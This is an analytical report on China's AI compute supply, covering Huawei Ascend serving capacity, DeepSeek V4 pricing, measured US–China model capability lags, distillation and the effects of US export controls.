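These results are for a much smaller model than V4-Pro. The previous Flash model takes up about 300 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, which suggests roughly 300 billion parameters. *RoofLang* (2026) calculates that V4-Pro reads 2.3 times as much data from memory as V4-Flash for each output token when the text is 64,000 tokens long. A 950DT would probably run V4-Pro at less than half the speed of the Flash model, though how it compares with Nvidia's chips might not change much.

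### What an ordinary customer gets

DeepSeek and Huawei tuned these systems themselves. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes a more typical experience. Yu, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, ran two versions of V4-Flash on one server with 16 Ascend 910 devices, using the Ascend edition of the open-source program vLLM.

The software needed twelve corrections before both versions worked. When the model's layers were split into two pipeline stages, one fault corrupted the output without stopping the program. Yu turned off several speed optimizations because they gave wrong results or made the service unstable. Memory errors in the kernels still crashed the service occasionally, so a separate program checked it every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary.

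Throughput peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests and fell when Yu added more. Zuo and colleagues ran 96 requests at once on each chip. The workloads differed, and Yu calls the measurements coarse observations. Later versions have probably fixed some of the faults. But the contrast suggests that capacity estimates based on Huawei's best results will be too high for many customers.

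DeepSeek's December release should help, but according to Faisal it leaves out the cache system, the separation of prefill from decode, and the software that balances work between copies of the model. Customers have to supply these themselves to match DeepSeek's speeds.

### Why serving is easier to move than pretraining

In pretraining, tens of thousands of chips work in sync on one model, and a single failure can stop them all, but a company that serves a model runs many separate copies. V4-Pro fits on a dozen 950DTs at 8 bits, and if one chip fails, only that copy's users notice. The company can start with a few Ascend machines, send them a small share of its requests, and add more machines as they prove reliable.

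Different copies of the model can run on different hardware. DeepSeek's serving software supports both Nvidia and Ascend chips, so the company can use whichever it has. Even a single copy can mix chips, since prefill and decode run separately. Huawei Cloud uses both 910Bs and 910Cs for prefill and keeps decode on the 910Cs, which have faster links.

This flexibility suits Huawei because its chips vary in performance. Huawei switches off faulty cores and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors, which produces the many Ascend 950 variants that Shan and Patel found. In a training run, the slowest chips would hold back the rest, but an operator serving a model can send those chips fewer requests.

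Serving also needs only the forward pass. Engineers do not have to write and tune kernels for the backward pass or the optimiser, and small rounding errors in one user's answer do not carry over into the next user's.

Small installations are less efficient, however, so operators who want low costs per token still need large, tightly connected machines. Huawei's paper on its cloud service describes one deployment of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 that uses all 768 dies of a CloudMatrix 384, with 288 for the experts and 480 for attention.

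### Why it is harder in volume

Serving a model occupies chips for as long as people use it, whereas training frees them when the run ends. Every new user also adds to the serving load. Decode is the harder stage to expand because it needs scarce HBM. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make fewer than half as many 950DTs as 950PRs in 2026.

Long texts make the shortage worse. For V4-Pro, *RoofLang* estimates the memory traffic per output token at 0.08 gibibytes (a gibibyte is about 1.07 gigabytes) for a text of 64,000 tokens and 1 gibibyte for a million tokens, nearly 13 times as much. At a million tokens, a 950DT could generate at most about 3,700 tokens per second across all its users, and a 950PR about 1,500. The real limits are lower because the calculation assumes the large batches that fit on Nvidia's GB300.

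Agents routinely work with such long texts, and a typical coding session in SemiAnalysis' recordings totals about 9 million tokens. Chinese consumption in spring 2026 is commonly put at 140 trillion tokens a day, which equals only about 15 million such sessions daily, or roughly one for every hundred people in China. If agents became as common there as chatbots, demand could grow many times over.

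### How many tokens could the machines serve?

A worked example shows what the existing machines could do. In July 2026, according to 钛媒体's *昇腾950超节点真机首展，专为万亿级大模型训练与高并发推理设计* (2026), more than 750 CloudMatrix 384s were in use worldwide:

750 × 384 = 288,000 chips

Suppose each request has 4,096 tokens of input and 1,024 of output. At the speeds that Zuo and colleagues measured with R1, a request takes:

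4,096 ÷ 5,655 + 1,024 ÷ 1,943 ≈ 1.25 seconds of one chip's time

One chip thus handles about 4,100 tokens per second. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and R1 has 37 billion, so a simple adjustment lowers this to about 3,100. If all 288,000 chips ran without a break:

288,000 × 3,100 × 86,400 ≈ 77 trillion tokens a day

Demand falls at night, chips break down, and some machines are used for training. If half the capacity is available, the total is about 38 trillion tokens a day, or 27% of the 140 trillion.

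Caching greatly raises the estimate of how much the chips can handle. In DeepSeek's live service, 97.2% of the input was in the cache. If the same chips handle coding-agent turns with 142,000 tokens of input, 444 of output and that share of cached text, each turn takes about 1.2 seconds of one chip's time. At half capacity, the machines would handle about 1,400 trillion tokens a day, ten times estimated Chinese demand. The real number would be lower because longer texts slow the chips down, but the two estimates still differ by a factor of more than 30.

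Token counts are therefore of little use for estimating how many chips a country needs unless they separate new input, cached input and output. Chinese machines can probably handle a large part of today's traffic if most of it is cached, but they fall well short if most of it is new text and long answers from a model of V4-Pro's size.

Huawei is also shipping more chips. It shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, according to 中财网's *DeepSeek生产级推理落地 昇腾出货翻倍带动产业链上行* (2026). To reach Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million for the year, it would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half.

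### Did prices fall?

At V4's release, DeepSeek charged up to 12 times as much for the Pro version as for Flash and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity". Republic World's *China's DeepSeek To Make Permanent 75% Price Cut* reports that the company expected the Pro price to drop sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 machines arrived in large numbers in the second half of the year.

The price fell earlier than that and then rose again. In May, before the new machines were available in quantity, DeepSeek made a 75% discount permanent, without saying whether a better supply of Huawei chips was the reason. At the end of June it announced a surcharge for busy hours that would have doubled the output price to about $1.77 per million tokens (Jiang, 2026, *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*). By August it planned to charge four times the existing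 rate during busy hours, according to PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Introduces Peak-Hour Pricing That Quadruples Current Levels* (2026).

The table gives V4-Pro's prices in dollars per million tokens. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) gives the launch price for output, and the launch prices for input are calculated from the size of the May cut. The latest prices are from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*.

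| | Launch, April | After the May cut | Off-peak, from August | Peak, from August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 0.0145 | 0.0036 | 0.022 | 0.044 |
| New input | 1.74 | 0.435 | 0.66 | 1.32 |
| Output | 3.48 | 0.87 | 1.98 | 3.96 |

Peak pricing applies for seven hours of the Chinese working day, Monday to Friday. The coding-agent turn in the earlier example cost about 1.0 cent at launch and 0.3 cents after the May cut. It now costs 0.7 cents off-peak and 1.3 cents at peak. Cached input costs more than at launch even off-peak, which suggests that the memory and storage for caches have become scarce too.

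DeepSeek's forecast has therefore not come true yet, but its condition has hardly been met either, since Huawei expected volume deliveries of the 950DT only around the turn of the year. V4-Pro's output now costs three times as much as V4-Flash's, down from twelve times, which fits the forecast and is closer to the difference in memory traffic. But Flash also became more expensive, rising from $0.28 per million output tokens at launch to $0.66 off-peak.

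### Other signs of shortage

DeepSeek also limits each account to 500 simultaneous requests to V4-Pro, compared with 2,500 to Flash. Gordon reports that other Chinese developers have raised prices and withdrawn subscriptions with unlimited use.

Some of this reflects a worldwide shortage rather than a Chinese one. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and large Chinese cloud companies had raised prices for access to models by as much as 463%, and that HBM prices had risen more than sixfold in six months. OpenAI and Anthropic, which can buy Nvidia's best chips, have also raised prices and limited use.

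Huawei's sold-out 910C and the rising price quotes for its 950 are better evidence of a specifically Chinese shortage. Competition for these chips may soon increase. Faisal cites reports from early December that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving money from their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic chips. DeepSeek would then have to compete with much larger companies for the 950DTs it needs for decode.

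## Does the shortage of chips hold Chinese labs back?

On most broad measures of ability, the best Chinese models of 2026 were four to eight months behind the best American ones. The chip shortage accounts for part of this lag. Chinese labs have kept the lag short by renting American chips and training on the outputs of American models, but both became much harder in the autumn of 2026.

### Measuring the lag in months

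The usual way to measure how far Chinese labs lag is to find how long ago an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. The time Chinese labs will need to match today's best American model is a forecast, and it will be longer than the measured lag if American progress has recently sped up.

Epoch AI takes the scores from its combined index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, applies a similar technique from school testing called item response theory. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability:

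p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Software then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, so the models need not have taken exactly the same tests. CAISI (2026) used this method to compare DeepSeek's V4-Pro with American models, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) did the same for the leading model of another Chinese company. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) used two indexes to estimate how far Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, lagged behind American models. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3's successor on simulated cyberattacks (UK AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

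| Chinese model | Released | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models since 2023 | – | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 on average, range 4–14 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | CAISI's tests | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | Tests that DeepSeek chose | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI's tests | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index, preliminary | 4.4–5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
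| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | UK AISI's simulated attacks | about 4 |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. V4-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on a university-run mathematics contest. On PortBench, where a model must rewrite a program in another language, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. CAISI wrote PortBench and has not published it, so developers cannot train for it. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems. scaling01 thinks it measures everyday usefulness rather than general ability.

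Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) cites 2.7%, from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3%, the lowest on record. These figures are hard to interpret because a small difference in scores can reflect a large difference in ability. On CAISI's fitted scale, GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4-Pro. Every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a given task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4-Pro's.

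The gap in capability can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points on its index. The frontier had gained 14 points a year since late 2024, a rate at which 8 points would take seven months. To gain 8 points in four months, the closed models must have been improving by about 24 points a year. In July, scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, with a 90% range of roughly 9 to 14 months.

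Moonshot's latest models show how quickly a Chinese lab can still improve. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Three months later Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as Anthropic's June model, Mythos 5, on three newer and better-defended networks. K3.1 Pro still trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Artificial Analysis index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

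### What companies told investors

Martin Lau, the president of WeChat's owner, Tencent, said on an earnings call on 18 November that the Commerce Department's rule on renting chips abroad "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the next versions of Tencent's models (ABC News, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, 2026). The department had announced the rule two days earlier.

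Alibaba warned the next day that the rule could affect some of its data-centre plans. According to Kok and colleagues, chief executive Eddie Wu said the company might lower its long-term expansion target. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Alibaba expects cloud growth to slow over the coming year and return to its previous pace in 2028. Money is not the constraint, since Alibaba's capital spending had risen 60% in a year, to 50.5 billion yuan for the quarter, and its revenue from AI cloud and computing services had risen 53%.

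Moonshot is more exposed to the shortage. It usually leaves about six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, cites a report in The Information that most of Moonshot's access to Nvidia chips came through foreign data centres, which were vital to training Kimi K3. The company has dropped a planned $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

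ByteDance faces trouble too, since bankers have paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve it. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, expects Chinese companies to compete for scarce domestic capacity. He thinks Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba are best placed because they invested early in their own data centres, while start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from their rivals.

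None of these statements measures an effect. The rule was only days old, and existing data centres have until February to get a licence. Many models released early in 2027 will have finished training before then. Companies also benefit from being able to blame delays on an outside cause. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was already behind schedule in November. The new rule can hardly be the main reason for that delay, though the wider chip shortage could be.

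There are few forecasts of the gap itself. According to Parekh, DeepSeek researchers estimated in internal discussions in October that the American lead could grow from between three and six months to nine months if they could no longer train on American models' outputs at all. The estimate predates the rule, so it probably leaves out the loss of rented chips. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, cites a CNBC report that the two restrictions together could widen the gap through 2027.

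### How far better methods can replace chips

In December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. The term covers anything that gets more out of the same computing power, such as better model designs, data and training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that reaching a given level of capability takes about a sixth of the computing power it took a year earlier.

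Suppose an American lab trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 30% utilisation, which comes to about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A Chinese lab with a tenth of the chips can manage 2.3 × 10²⁵ in the same time. If it has the same methods and they keep improving sixfold a year, it can match that model after:

ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months

If both labs also expand their computing power 4.3-fold a year, the average for notable models since 2010, the Chinese lab catches up with the old model sooner:

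ln 10 ÷ ln (6 × 4.3) ≈ 0.71 years, or about 8.5 months

A Chinese lab with a tenth of the American leader's computing power stays 8.5 months behind for as long as that ratio holds. Better methods do not close the gap, because the American lab uses them too. If the Chinese lab's computing power only doubles each year while the leader's grows 4.3-fold, the lag reaches about 14 months after two years.

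The calculation also assumes that the Chinese lab learns of each improvement immediately. If it learns of them six months late, the 8.5 months become about 12. The lab must run experiments to find its own improvements, and the leader can run ten for every one the lab runs. This is why Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Better training methods help less with serving models to users. Some produce smaller models that need less memory, but a lab with a tenth of the memory bandwidth can still run only about a tenth as many copies of the same model. Models that write long answers use up this capacity faster. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model wrote 150 million tokens to complete the index, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models.

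### Distillation and unreleased models

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates that the United States has about six times as much installed computing power as Chinese companies can use. Under the formula above, that gap implies a lag of about 12 months if only methods improve, or 7 months if the leaders' computing power also grows 4.3-fold a year. Most of the measured lags are shorter. The comparison is crude because national totals include chips used to serve customers, but it suggests that Chinese labs have had some help beyond their own chips and methods.

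Distillation is the most likely source. A lab sends prompts to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The lab can also use the stronger model to grade the answers its own model gives. This saves chips because the lab doesn't have to search for good answers by trial and error. At an illustrative $25 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens of answers would cost $250,000, about the quoted price of seven Ascend 950DTs.

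Training on American models' output is common in China. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using this output. Anthropic and OpenAI began to police the practice much more aggressively in September. Chinese researchers cited by Parekh say that the companies' newest models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. Moonshot has reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta instead.

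It is uncertain how much distillation contributes. The DeepSeek researchers' forecast implies that it is worth three to six months, but this is an informal guess reported second-hand. scaling01 found that since the autumn of 2025 the leading Chinese labs had gained faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having fewer chips. This is consistent with distillation, but scaling01 also considers other explanations: following is easier than leading, labs can train specifically for the index's well-known tests, and the comparison picked out the two fastest-growing Chinese labs.

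Distillation is also limited because a lab can only copy a model it can access. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the general public did not get a model of that class until Fable 5 was released on 9 June. For those three and a half months, most outsiders could not distil Mythos Preview or include it in a comparison of public models. Chinese labs have unreleased models too, but scaling01 argues that American labs test theirs more thoroughly for safety before release, which could add another month to the real lead. If American labs keep their strongest models internal for longer, the measured gap could shrink while the real gap grows.

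### Do controls preserve the American lead?

Rhodium describes two American camps. Anthropic and many China hawks want tighter controls to protect the American lead in computing power. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and other opponents think tighter controls would make China self-reliant sooner and give up a chance to keep it dependent on American chips.

Rhodium used two scenarios to test the hawks' first premise, that controls keep the lead large. In the transactional scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the strict one, Washington stops smuggling, remote access and H200 exports. The table converts Rhodium's ratios into months with the same formula as before.

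| Rhodium's scenario | US lead in computing power | Lag if only methods improve | Lag if leaders' chips also grow 4.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional, 2027 | 7 times | 13 months | 7 months |
| Strict, 2027 | 12 times | 17 months | 9 months |
| Transactional, 2030, weak Chinese production | 5 times | 11 months | 6 months |
| Transactional, 2030, strong Chinese production | 3 times | 7 months | 4 months |
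| Strict, 2030, weak Chinese production | 17 times | 19 months | 10 months |
| Strict, 2030, strong Chinese production | 5 times | 11 months | 6 months |

Strict enforcement preserves a much larger lead in chips. But by 2030, the size of that lead depends at least as much on Chinese factories as on American policy, since a strong expansion of Chinese chip production would reduce it to five times even under strict controls. The time gained is also less than one might expect from the ratios. In 2027, strict enforcement adds only two to four months to the calculated lag compared with the transactional approach.

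Whether a few months matter depends on the hawks' second premise, about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. No evidence can yet settle the dispute over it. Rhodium thinks that models that build their successors without human help are not yet possible but may be close. If the first lab to build one gains a decisive lead, even three months could matter a great deal. Anthropic adds that the United States can risk slowing its own development for safety only if China slows down too. Huang and his allies reply that self-improvement is another step in ordinary AI development, in which case a few months' lead would matter much less.

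A better argument for the importance of chips is that a country with 12 times the computing power can run about 12 times as many copies of an equally good model, and so get far more work done with AI. This argument does not depend on self-improvement. Tests of individual models do not measure this advantage.

### Do controls help Huawei?

Export controls have increased demand for Huawei's chips, and the opposing camp's first argument is that this gives the company a captive market. But Huawei already sells all it can make, and its foundry, SMIC, is running at 98% of capacity. Kok and colleagues report that buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips. More orders won't increase production of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2027 if there isn't enough high-bandwidth memory for them. Higher demand raises prices and gives Chinese manufacturers more reason to invest, but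 any resulting increase in production would come later.

The captive market has a faster effect on software. Because Nvidia chips are scarce, engineers at companies such as DeepSeek and Meituan are improving the software for Chinese chips, which gives Huawei the feedback from demanding customers that it used to lack. The argument that export controls backfire is well supported here, and the improvements will remain useful to Huawei even if the United States later relaxes the controls.

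Export controls affect Chinese self-reliance in two opposing ways. Restrictions on finished chips increase demand for Huawei's products, while restrictions on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory limit how many it can make. Selling China more finished chips while still refusing it the machines to make them would reduce demand for Huawei's products without helping it produce more.

It is less clear that American sales would slow the drive for self-reliance, which began long before the November rule. Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s even though Washington was willing to license exports. Opponents of the controls can answer that Beijing refuses American chips because Washington has cut off the supply before. Tan Kong Yam, an economist in Singapore, told Kok and colleagues that China had learned it could not depend on the goodwill of individual American business leaders.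 Washington may also find it hard to use Chinese dependence as leverage more than once, since every threat gives buyers another reason to stop relying on American chips.

American companies have lost sales in China, but it is hard to tell how much of the loss is due to American policy and how much to Chinese policy. Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to the analyst Sigrid Wang, and has now halted its licensed sales there. But the H200s that Beijing held up were worth nearly seven times as much as Nvidia's last quarter of licensed sales, so in this case Chinese policy cost Nvidia more than American policy did. Some of the lost sales also free up memory for newer chips that Nvidia can sell elsewhere.

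### The Chinese view and the middle ground

China's Commerce Ministry said on 17 November that it firmly opposed the restrictions on remote access, and that they interfered in normal trade and disrupted supply chains. In the state newspaper Global Times, Tao quoted Xiang Ligang, a telecoms expert, as saying that the gap between the top models "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are so expensive. But Xiang thought China could match or surpass the United States in making practical AI affordable. Ma Jihua, another analyst quoted in the article, expected that a long halt in H200 shipments would speed up the move to domestic chips for running existing models.

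Some evidence supports Xiang's point about cost. At launch prices, V4-Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven CAISI benchmarks. Its costs ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. This advantage is modest, and DeepSeek's later surcharges suggest that it also depends on the supply of chips.

In Rhodium's transactional scenario, a middle position, Chinese companies would rent chips from American cloud providers, which would earn revenue and could later switch the chips off. This would work only if the United States first cut off access through smugglers and unregulated foreign data centres, because Chinese companies would otherwise have little reason to accept American supervision. They may refuse it even then, since fear of American surveillance is probably one reason they rent in Southeast Asia.

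Rhodium thinks a muddled path between its two scenarios is most likely, because shifting influence within the White House and fear of Chinese retaliation keep Washington from committing to either. The United States could then lose sales without enforcing the controls well enough to gain much of a lead, while China continues to build its own industry.

### What would tell the accounts apart

Chinese models trained after February 2027 will give the first good evidence of whether the chip shortage holds Chinese labs back, as long as they are evaluated on tests their developers have not seen. If their lag behind American models grows to nine months or more by the end of 2027, the restrictions are probably working. If the lag stays at four to six months while the American lead in chips doubles, chips matter less than supporters of the restrictions believe.

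Comparing companies would help to separate the effect of losing chips from the effect of losing distillation. Moonshot trained on rented Nvidia chips, while Meituan says it trained on domestic ones. If Moonshot falls behind and Meituan does not, the loss of rented chips is the likelier cause. If companies that relied heavily on the outputs of American models slow down whatever chips they use, the likelier cause is the loss of those outputs.

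The best test of whether the controls are speeding up self-reliance is CXMT's capacity for high-bandwidth memory in 2028, because new equipment takes time to install. If that capacity goes well beyond the 100,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis forecast before the November rule, it would support the claim that controls backfire, especially if CXMT shifts capacity away from ordinary memory while ordinary memory is still selling well.

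Beijing's response to any new offer of American chips would also help show whether such sales slow China's own chip industry. They do if Beijing admits H200s in large numbers and Chinese companies then cancel orders with Huawei. If Beijing keeps the H200s out, or admits them while companies keep buying every Ascend chip they can get, Washington has less influence over Chinese self-reliance than either American camp assumes.
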